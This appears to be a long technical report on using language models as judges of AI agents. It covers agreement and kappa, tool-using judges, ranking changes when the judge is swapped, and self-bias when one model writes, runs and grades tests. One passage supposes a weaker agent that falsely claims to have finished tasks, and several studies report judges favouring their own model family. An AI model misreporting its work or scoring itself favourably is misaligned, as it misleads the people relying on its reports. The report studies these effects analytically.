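| Judge | Weights | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | private | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 86.4% | 0.72 |
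| gpt-oss-120b | open | 85.4% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | private | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | open | 64.5% | 0.29 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which IBM used to recommend for some regions, scored much closer to chance on this test than gpt-oss-120b. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 means less, because the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 and several other models but don't list gpt-oss-120b among them. None of these cases is an agent run, and a judge that can spot a wrong proof may still overlook a wrong tool call. The judges' ranking also changed considerably from one test to the next.

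On MT-Bench, which consists of pairs of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance and equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. But with chance agreement of one third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw agreement leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa appears to include them. Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound.

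### Judges that check what happened

Even a judge that reads the transcript perfectly will miss errors that the transcript doesn't show. Suppose the HR agent could also book time off. It calls the booking tool, the tool returns "OK", and the agent tells nwaters that 5 January is booked. If the tool saved the wrong date, the judge would have to check the booking record to find the error.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a transcript can lack. One is the state of the system after the run, such as its files, database records or screen contents. The other is outside knowledge, such as the current prescribing information needed to check a dosage the agent recommended. A judge with tools can look up either before it decides. Such a judge is itself an agent, because it chooses a check, reads the result and then either checks something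 else or gives a verdict.

Checks run by code can catch failures that a judge reading the transcript misses. In Jain and Sandhu's study of simulated customers, code found 54 runs in which the customer did not carry out an expected action on the phone. The judge had given 23 of those runs full marks.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge. They collected 516 agent results from 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. For all but the search tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the system to its final state, which the judge could then explore.

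Each judge's F1 score combines the share of good runs it passed with the share of its passes that were right.

F1 = 2 × good runs passed / (2 × good runs passed + bad runs passed + good runs failed)

F1 has the same weakness as raw agreement when most runs are good. In the invented HR example, Judge A, which passes everything, would have an F1 of 94.7%, and the far more useful Judge B would have 94.2%. With equal numbers of good and bad runs, Judge A would drop to 67% and Judge B to 90%.

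| Judge | Weights | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | private | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | private | 75.1% | not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | open | 64.8% | not tested |
| Kimi K2 | open | 64.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3 235B | open | 58.5% | not tested |

With tools, DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher than any of the 13 models did without them, including Gemini 3 Pro. Tools raised the scores of both DeepSeek, an open model, and Gemini, a private one, by about 13 points. A team that has to run its own judge may gain more from giving the model access to the evidence than from looking for a larger model.

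On file and database tasks, a transcript alone may not be enough to judge a run accurately. Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successful and failed runs for these tasks, so a judge that passed every run would score about 67%. Without tools, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 60% on the file tasks and 66% on the database tasks. With tools, it improved to 73% on both, but it still made many mistakes even though it could check the evidence.

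The gains varied by task. Both models gained most on presentations, 25 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 31 for GPT-5-mini, probably because it is hard to tell from a list of actions whether a shape ended up in the right place. DeepSeek also gained 19 points on the harder web searches, but it had started unusually low. With tools it reached 82%, close to the roughly 81% that several other models scored without them. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five evidence-gathering judges on three tests, and they suggest that tests based on preferences between answers measure this ability poorly.

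Giving the judge more turns to investigate improved its verdicts, especially when it had been allowed only a few. Increasing its reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 72% at low effort to 76% at medium, then fell to 74% at the highest setting. Accuracy seems to be limited by whether the judge looks in the right place and understands what it finds.

For these checks, the team must be able to restore the system to the state the agent left it in. The judge should work on a copy, preferably with read-only tools, or it might change the records it is inspecting. Web pages are harder to preserve, so a judge that searches a month later may find different evidence.

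If the team knows exactly what the final records should contain, code can check them without a model, as in τ-bench. After the run, a short script reads the booking record for nwaters and checks the date. A judge with tools is more useful when many results would be acceptable, as with a presentation or a written report. For the HR agent, code could check the booking record while gpt-oss-120b checks only whether the agent's reply matches the record.

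## What happens to scores and rankings when the judge is replaced?

A team may have to replace its judge because the provider withdraws the model, because a better one comes out, or because an upgrade changes the default, as IBM's did. Even if the team grades the same recorded runs again, the results can change in three ways. Scores can rise or fall together because the new judge is more lenient or stricter. Individual verdicts can flip, so that a run that passed before now fails. The agents' ranking can also change.

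Each of these changes can happen without the others. Suppose the old judge passed 80 of 100 runs. If the new judge fails 10 of those and passes 10 of the other 20, the score stays at 80%, although a fifth of the verdicts have changed. A developer who reads the failed runs to find bugs would find that half of them had passed under the old judge. A stricter judge could instead lower every agent's score by 10 points without changing the ranking. A team choosing between two agents would make the same choice, but a team that requires 75% before release might reject an agent it had already approved.

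In published experiments, replacing the judge usually changed the scores. The systems' ranking mostly stayed the same when they differed widely in quality, but it was much less reliable when they were close in quality.

### Measuring a change of order

Suppose a company has four versions of its HR agent and grades the same runs with two judges. These results are invented:

| Agent | Old judge | New judge |
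|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 71% |
| B | 76% | 63% |
| C | 74% | 66% |
| D | 60% | 50% |

Every score falls by 8 to 13 points, but only B and C change places. Kendall's tau measures this kind of change by looking at each pair of agents. If C pairs are in the same order under both judges, D pairs are in the opposite order and there are *n* agents, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

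Four agents make six pairs. Five keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means both rankings are identical, 0 means half the pairs have reversed, and −1 means all of them have. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2.

The meaning of a given tau depends on the number of agents ranked. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by 0.33 with four agents, but by less than 0.01 with 25.

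Many studies instead report Spearman's correlation, which compares each agent's two ranks and gives extra weight to large moves. Spearman's correlation is 0.80 in this example and is usually higher than tau, so a Spearman figure from one study is not directly comparable to a tau from another.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes gave a human ranking of the nine chatbots that wrote the answers. Five judges then each compared every pair of answers in both orders. If a judge picked a different chatbot each time, the result counted as a tie.

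Han and Kim preregistered their predictions and analysis plan. They expected the judges to disagree with many individual votes but still rank the chatbots much as people did, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges did disagree with many votes, but the median tau was only 0.67.

The table also covers the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a statistically clear preference. A judge could match that preference, contradict it or show no clear preference.

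| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs, of 36 | Matched | Contradicted | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Haiku's ranking reversed 2 of the 36 pairs and Luna's reversed 15, so switching from Haiku to Luna would change the order of at least 13 pairs.

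Much of the spread comes from Luna. Without it, the median tau is 0.78, which just misses the threshold. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that setting or the model itself is the cause. But Haiku 4.5 also ran without reasoning and tied for first.

When Anthropic's chatbots faced another company's, Luna scored them about 0.25 higher than the voters did, on a scale where a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. The voters had put Anthropic's three chatbots in the last three places, so this difference alone could reverse the order of many pairs.

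The two larger Claude judges matched the voters less closely than Haiku did. A vote records which answer one visitor liked, and a stronger model may give more weight to whether the answer is correct, so the weaker match doesn't show that the larger models are worse judges.

These results are a warning for teams that test agents, but they can't be applied directly to agent testing. The judges compared chat answers, with no tool calls to check and no reference answer. All five judges were private models. Han and Kim had planned to include an open-weight judge, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

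### Accurate judges that give different scores

A judge that is nearly always right can still change the score. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten judges, including gpt-oss-120b, on 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to very difficult exam questions. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the official solution, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. It marked all 600 answers with each combination of three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, giving 3,600 verdicts per judge. On average, 96.5% of the verdicts were right.

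The judges differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. It was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a gap of 56.1 points. Gemini did not pass 56 points more answers, because both judges made few errors. Converting the percentages into counts gives the effect on the score:

| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Effect on the pass rate |
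|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |

A team that replaced gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 3.7 Flash would therefore see its pass rate rise by about 6 points with no change in the answers. Terra made more than twice as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but they mostly cancel out, so the score it gives is close to the true one.

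Most of the disagreement came from a small number of answers. On 429 of the 600 answers, all 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict. Changing only the model flipped 4.1% of verdicts on average, but 36.5% on the 47 most disputed answers. Agent runs probably include a larger share of disputed cases than exam questions with an official solution, so changing the judge may flip more verdicts on agent runs.

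The prompt affected leniency too. gpt-oss-120b's fell from 64% with the shortest prompt to 14% with the longest.

The error counts are somewhat uncertain. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated that verdict as correct, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would not be counted as an error. The most lenient judge came from the same company as the model that wrote the answers, which may have influenced its verdicts.

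### Upgrades within one model family

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines replacing a judge with a newer or larger version of the same model. The study tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. It measured how often each judge chose the better of two answers in three collections, then compared each version with the next.

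Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. On LLMBar, a collection that includes deliberately misleading answers, this step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%, and the largest Qwen3 reached 68%. On PandaLM, which covers a broad mix of subjects, the smallest model scored 78% and the largest 77%. No step between neighbouring MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points in any collection.

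A team could easily overlook that a MiniMax upgrade can change its results without changing the judge's accuracy. The old and new judges can be right about different cases. Yang and colleagues' statistical test compares the number of cases that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one did. If there were 50 of each among PandaLM's 894 cases, accuracy would be the same but 100 verdicts would have changed.

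Yang and colleagues did not use the judges to rank systems, so their results don't show how upgrading the judge would affect a leaderboard. The results suggest that paying for a larger judge may bring little benefit on some kinds of work.

### Two tests in which the order held

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to grade complete agent runs. Its test, Proactivity-Gym, is for agents that look for useful work without being asked, such as noticing from a photo that a shop has sent the wrong cable. Each run covers seven to ten simulated days. The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and agent software 90 times each, for a total of 2,070 runs. Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash both graded every run, using the same prompts and without being told which agent had produced it.

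Gemini gave much higher scores than Qwen for whether the work was correct and well supported (an average of 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.43) and for whether it was complete and usable (0.35, compared with 0.18). But it gave slightly lower scores than Qwen for how much a user would trust the agent.

Despite these shifts, the two judges ranked the 23 combinations almost identically on overall capability, with a Spearman correlation of 0.999. With no ties, this means that one adjacent pair swapped places.

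A stable order was likely because the agents' capability scores ranged from 14 to 67 out of 100 and each was an average over 90 runs. The capability score also includes checks by code, whose results were the same whichever model was the judge. But those checks can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was also high on two measures that depended entirely on the judges: 0.97 for trust and 0.95 for whether the agent dealt with an urgent task first and postponed a competing one.

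*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven agents that help researchers with unfinished projects. For each task, the judge marks about 16 checklist items as met or not met. As judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash marked 82% of 9,874 items as met and Qwen3.8-Flash marked 88%. They disagreed on 715 items, and Qwen was the one that marked the item as met in 648 of them. On the 20 tasks used to compare rankings, two neighbouring agents swapped places and the other five kept their ranks.

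That ranking used the share of items each agent passed. The order was a little less stable when an agent got credit only for tasks where it passed every item. Across three judges, the average Spearman correlation was 0.90 with this strict scoring and 0.95 with partial credit. A team that ranks its agents by IBM's journey success, which is also all-or-nothing, should therefore expect a new judge to change the ranking more than it would with partial credit.

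### Why a stricter judge need not change the order

A little algebra explains how scores can move so much while the order holds. Let *p* be the share of an agent's runs that are really good, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge passes some good runs and some bad ones, so the measured pass rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c) = (1 − c) + p × (s + c − 1)

If *s* and *c* are the same for every agent and add up to more than 1, a better agent gets a higher expected score. Under these conditions, switching to a judge with different values of *s* and *c* changes the scores but not the ranking, apart from chance.

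The gaps between agents do shrink. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 76%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 69%. The real gap of 10 points becomes 7, so chance can reverse the ranking more easily.

Larger reversals occur when the judge's error rates differ between agents. Suppose the weaker agent always confidently claims to have finished, and the judge catches only half of its failures. Its score becomes 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 78%, which puts it ahead of the better agent's 76%. Replacing this judge with one that checks such claims would restore the correct order, but the team might mistake the change in ranking for a fault in the new judge.

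A judge's error rates differ between real agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test on web-browsing agents whose runs experts had labelled. The researchers estimated a judge's error rates from all the agents but one, then used them to correct the remaining agent's score. Depending on which agent they left out, the corrected score was off by as much as 10 points in one direction or 19 in the other.

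A more accurate judge makes fewer errors that could favor some agents over others, so it should rank agents better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested this on agents that operate phone apps, using 30 judges that combined different models and judging methods. A judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, had a correlation of 0.87 with how closely its ranking of the agents matched the one based on human labels. Judges with higher sensitivity also tended to rank agents better, but sensitivity was only weakly related to whether their estimated success rates were right. A judge that ranks agents well may therefore be unsuitable for deciding whether an agent has reached a 75% success rate.

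### Close agents change places first

The gap between two agents' success rates affects how reliably they are ranked at least as much as the choice of judge does. *GAUGE* compared judges' rankings of 25 customer-service agents with the agents' actual success rates, measured mostly by code. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the worse agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs. When the difference was smaller, it did so in 31% of pairs.

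The study also lists the agents' ranks under a second judge, GPT-5.5, which gave marks about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The overall order was similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Counting the pairs in the two lists gives a tau of 0.79, and the reversed pairs were very unevenly spread:

| Pairs of agents | Number of pairs | Reversed by the change of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the top 13 | 78 | 24 |
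| One in the top 13, one below | 156 | 0 |
| Both below the top 13 | 66 | 7 |

Both judges put the same 13 agents at the top, so a team could have used either to rule out the weaker half. They disagreed about which of the 13 was best. When GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the judge, one version of Qwen3-235B rose from 12th to 4th, and the agent with the highest actual success rate, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 4th to 9th.

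A high correlation across models of widely varying quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank models that are close in quality. A company choosing a model for its HR agent has usually ruled out the poor models already, and the order of the two or three that remain may depend on which judge it uses.

### What the judge has to decide

Rankings depend less on the judge when the judge has a clear question to answer. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 graded the same 480 pieces of reasoning by eight web agents. The two judges' rankings agreed most on tasks set on Reddit, where the judge mostly had to check whether the agent had cited the decisive piece of evidence. They agreed less on shopping tasks, where a good decision depends on many features of a product. GPT-5.1 graded everything twice, and the paper reports the higher agreement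 for each kind of task, so agreement would probably be a little lower with a single grading.

When answers are short and factual, even a very crude judge can rank models well. In 2024, *Judging the Judges* found that a program that only looked for the expected text in a model's answer ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although its verdicts agreed with people's much less often. This works only if the program's mistakes affect all the models equally. In the nwaters test, an excellent agent could finish last because it writes the date differently from the reference.

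The judge also has less influence on the ranking when code determines part of the score. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, replacing the judge lowered most models' scores on answerable questions. The rankings under the old and new judges had a correlation of 0.66 on these questions alone and 0.91 on a broader accuracy measure. Code graded the unanswerable questions by looking for keywords, and those scores stayed the same, which probably helped keep the ranking on the broader measure more stable.

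Even among open-ended tests, the effect of replacing the judge varies. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used four judges to rank chat models on two sets of questions. Tau between pairs of judges was 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval and 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. A tau of 0.42 means that 29% of the pairs of models changed order. Some of the answers had been cut off, which may have affected these figures. But the judges were the same in both tests, so judges that rank models similarly on one set of questions may not do so on another.

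### How many cases are enough?

When a new judge flips verdicts at random, a ranking is more likely to hold if there are more test cases. Suppose two agents have 50 runs each and the old judge passes 39 and 37 of them. If the new judge flips 7% of verdicts, about the rate in ARE-bench, it changes about seven of the 100 verdicts. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the gap between the agents would typically move by √7, or about 2.6 runs, which is more than the gap of 2. With 500 runs each and the same pass rates, the gap would be 20 runs and the typical movement √70, or about 8, so the order would probably hold.

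Nine out of ten flips in ARE-bench went in the same direction, however, so they were not random. If they affect both agents equally, the ranking is even less likely to change than this calculation suggests. But if they mostly affect one agent, testing more cases will only reinforce the new ranking.

Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons for the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference. With Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 25 comparisons were enough to reproduce that preference reliably for 22 of the pairs. With GPT-6 Luna, even 100 comparisons were not enough for 16 of them.

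## What goes wrong when one model fills several roles?

A team that accepts IBM's defaults can end up using gpt-oss-120b to run a new agent, simulate its user and judge its performance, and the same model may also write the test cases.

IBM also publishes a guide to moving existing agents from Llama 3.2 90B Vision to gpt-oss-120b. A careful team would run both versions of its agent through the same tests before switching. With the default evaluator, gpt-oss-120b would score both versions, including the one that runs on gpt-oss-120b. IBM reports that gpt-oss-120b did better on response time, error handling and conversation quality in tests of 256 production agents, but doesn't say who or what scored the tests.

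The risk is self-bias, a model's tendency to rate itself higher than other models rate it, either as a judge or through tests it wrote. This can happen when a judge prefers text that resembles its own. Even without that preference, it can happen when a test writer makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### A mistake that the test writer and the agent share

Suppose a British company writes 50 user stories for its HR agent, and five of them contain a date such as 03/02/2025, meaning 3 February. The model that writes the test cases reads the date in the American order and puts 2025-03-02 in the reference. During the test, the simulated employee types the date as it appears in the story. An agent that runs on the same model as the test writer misreads the date in the same way, looks up 2 March and passes, while an agent that runs on another model correctly looks up 3 February and fails.

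Apart from those five cases, each agent handles 40 of the other 45 correctly:

| Agent | Requests handled correctly | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the test writer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Different model | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The worse agent scores ten points higher. A different judge wouldn't change this, because code compares the dates, and they match. Running the reference as a check wouldn't expose the error either, since 2 March is a valid date.

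Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much shared errors of this kind contribute to self-bias. They had seven models, two of them open-weight, write exam questions with answers, and then tested the models on their own questions and on each other's. Because some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. A model's self-bias is then

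B = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

A model that is average on the human-written test and has a self-bias of 0.10 would score 10% above average on a test it wrote itself. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient of the test at a time:

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
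|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Choice of subject matter | The model's questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Writing style | Human questions, which the model reworded | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

The three effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Wrong answers make up 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language. The invented date error belongs to this category, so it illustrates the largest of the three sources of self-bias.

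The mathematics behind this is short. Let *p*ᵢ(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model also wrote the key, the two match with probability Σ *p*ᵢ(y)². If model *j* wrote the key, they match with probability Σ *p*ᵢ(y)*p*ⱼ(y). Averaging the first quantity over both models and subtracting the second leaves

½ Σ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

which is never negative. If one model reads the ambiguous date as March 80% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, they match their own keys 68% and 82% of the time, but each other's only 26% of the time.

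This holds for the average of the two models, but one model can still score higher with the other's answer key. For example, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise would match its own key 52% of the time and a perfect key 60% of the time.

Relative to the others, some of the seven models did worse on model-written tests in general than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to these models probably having seen the human-written tests during training. A statistical check found signs of this exposure for both open-weight models in mathematics and for four of the seven models in language. Prior exposure raises a model's score on the human-written test and so lowers its measured self-bias. Measured self-bias near or below zero is therefore weak evidence that a model writes fair tests.

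### Mixing test writers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called SILENCER, combines several test writers. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and check each answer key against the other models' answers. The last step merges the tests, taking more questions from the tests whose results agree best with those of the merged test.

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The extra work used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

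Most of the improvement came from merging. With one generation method, the first three steps reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests in equal parts then reduced it to 0.022, and weighting them reduced it to 0.014. Merging helps partly because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can gain an unfair advantage on only that seventh. In another comparison, self-bias was 0.030 with three test writers and 0.005 with seven.

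A team could copy the most useful part of Yuan and colleagues' study by having three models from different makers each write a third of its test cases. The study covered only exam questions, though. An agent's test case has several expected arguments and often more than one valid path, so two copies of a model have more opportunities to make the same mistake, and also more opportunities to differ.

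### When the test writer is also the judge

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the model that writes the tests also marks them. The main task was translation, which involves no tools or conversation. The study used three private models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best available in 2025. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 texts, and all three translated them.

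Xu and colleagues define self-bias by ranks. If θ(i, k) is the average rank of model *i* on the tests of model *k*, and there are *n* models, then

biasᵢ = θ(i, i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ θ(i, k), summed over the other models *k*

First place is rank 1, so a negative number means a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. For example, Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own tests, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. Its self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550, or about half a place in a field of three. Each model came first on its own tests when the results were averaged over the four directions into English.

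The researchers then tested the two roles separately. To isolate the effect of writing the tests, they scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation-quality model unrelated to the three models being compared. To isolate the effect of judging, they had the models score translations of human-written texts.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the tests | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
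| Wrote the tests and judged | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Judged human-written tests | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote the tests and judged than when they only wrote the tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT showed even more bias when they only judged. The researchers warn against comparing the last row directly with the others, because the texts were different. So the results show that judging adds to the bias from writing tests, but the evidence that writing tests adds to the bias from judging is weaker.

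The measure also exaggerates self-preference somewhat. It uses the other models' rankings as the fair standard, but those models favour themselves too, which lowers the first model's position in their rankings. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative self-preference rather than distance from the truth.

### Why a model's own texts suit it

Xu and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a model writing a text and its reference translation together can avoid anything it would struggle to translate. When Gemini wrote texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, its average translation-error score was 8.49 if it wrote only the text and 2.73 if it also wrote the translation. The difference was much smaller for GPT and Claude. IBM's `generate` command partly avoids this problem because people write the user stories, so the model can't choose easier ones.

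The other cause is a model's writing habits. In the languages it handles less well, each model produced texts that resembled its own other texts, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. Gemini sometimes repeated itself, as in a text about mobile phones in Aymara, an Andean language, that used the word for "activities" dozens of times. When Gemini translated this text, it wrote a normal sentence about "carrying out various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at cleaning up its own broken texts, which raised its score on tests it had written.

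Such repetition affected 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Claude had the strongest self-bias when it both wrote and judged, so repetition can't be the main explanation for self-bias in every model.

The bias depended heavily on the language. For Kurdish, Gemini's self-bias was 0.005, effectively zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini had more training text in Kurdish than in Bemba, Aymara or Luo, and so wrote more varied Kurdish texts. That can't fully explain the difference between languages, because Claude's self-bias in Kurdish was still −0.425. When the models wrote the source texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, every model's self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15.

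More varied tests reduced self-bias, but they evidently can't correct a biased judge. The researchers compared the 50 most similar of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. With the independent metric as judge, the varied set reduced self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and eliminated it for Claude. When the test writer also judged, Claude's bias only fell from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT's barely changed.

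A smaller experiment with open-ended chat questions gave similar results. In Bemba, self-bias ranged from −0.180 to −0.385. In English and Korean it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.2 for GPT. This is mildly reassuring for a company that tests an HR agent in English, where a test writer's habits of style probably matter less, but it doesn't protect against a misread date.

None of these results covers gpt-oss-120b. Xu and colleagues tried three open-weight models as test writers, but their texts in the rarer languages were not good enough, so the study includes them only as models being tested. The private models mostly agreed on how to rank these three. A biased evaluator can still rank models correctly when they are much weaker than the evaluator and differ clearly from one another.

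### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may give its own model's work higher marks because it is biased or because that work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing these marks with those the judge gives other models doesn't separate the two explanations. It instead compares the judge's marks for its own model's answers with trusted marks for the same answers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, manage without trusted marks by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four families of open-weight models and collected 9,312 judgments on pairs of chat answers. No judge marked its own answers, only those of another model in its family. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50% would mean winning half the comparisons:

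| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Every family got more support from its own judge than from the other judges. The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, after allowing for how much support the other judges gave those families. Only comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the other families' answers, while the Yi judge supported Yi's very slightly less than the others', but the other judges also gave Qwen's answers more support and Yi's less.

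Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and on average the judges gave about twice the probability to text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They treat this as a correlation, since something else could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be favored.

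Not all models show self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for answer quality, but hardly any in two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality deserved.

### Do judges favour agents from their own family?

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that handle customer complaints. The agent has to get the details from a simulated customer and offer a suitable remedy. Judges then rate from 1 to 5 how well it treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how fair the outcome was.

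Four judges marked the same conversations by seven agents. Some judges are more generous than others, so the researchers expressed each mark as standard deviations above or below that judge's average, then compared it with the mean of the other three judges' marks.

| Judge | Advantage for its own model, in standard deviations | Its model's rank, by this judge | Its model's rank, by the other three |
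|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 5th | 5th, 5th, 6th |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 3rd | 3rd, 3rd, 3rd |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2nd | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 1st | 1st, 1st, 1st |

All four advantages are statistically significant but too small to change the ranking. Llama's is roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which could still matter when an agent scores near a required minimum or two agents have close scores. The judges didn't favour every related model. On the standardised scale, GPT-5 gave GPT-4o mini lower marks than the other judges did.

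*GAUGE* found a larger gap on customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave most agents higher marks than GPT-5.5 did, but the difference was 0.75 points greater for Claude agents than for the rest, on a seven-point scale. *GAUGE* describes this as self-preference by the Claude judge. A difference between two judges could equally mean that GPT-5.5 was too hard on Claude agents, however, and the agents' actual success rates give some support to that reading:

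| Agent | Rank by actual success | Rank by Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, higher temperature | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, higher temperature | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The Claude judge put both versions of Opus 4.6 below their true rank and all three OpenAI agents above theirs. Both judges favoured something about the OpenAI agents. A team that checked only whether judges preferred their own model family would have missed this shared bias.

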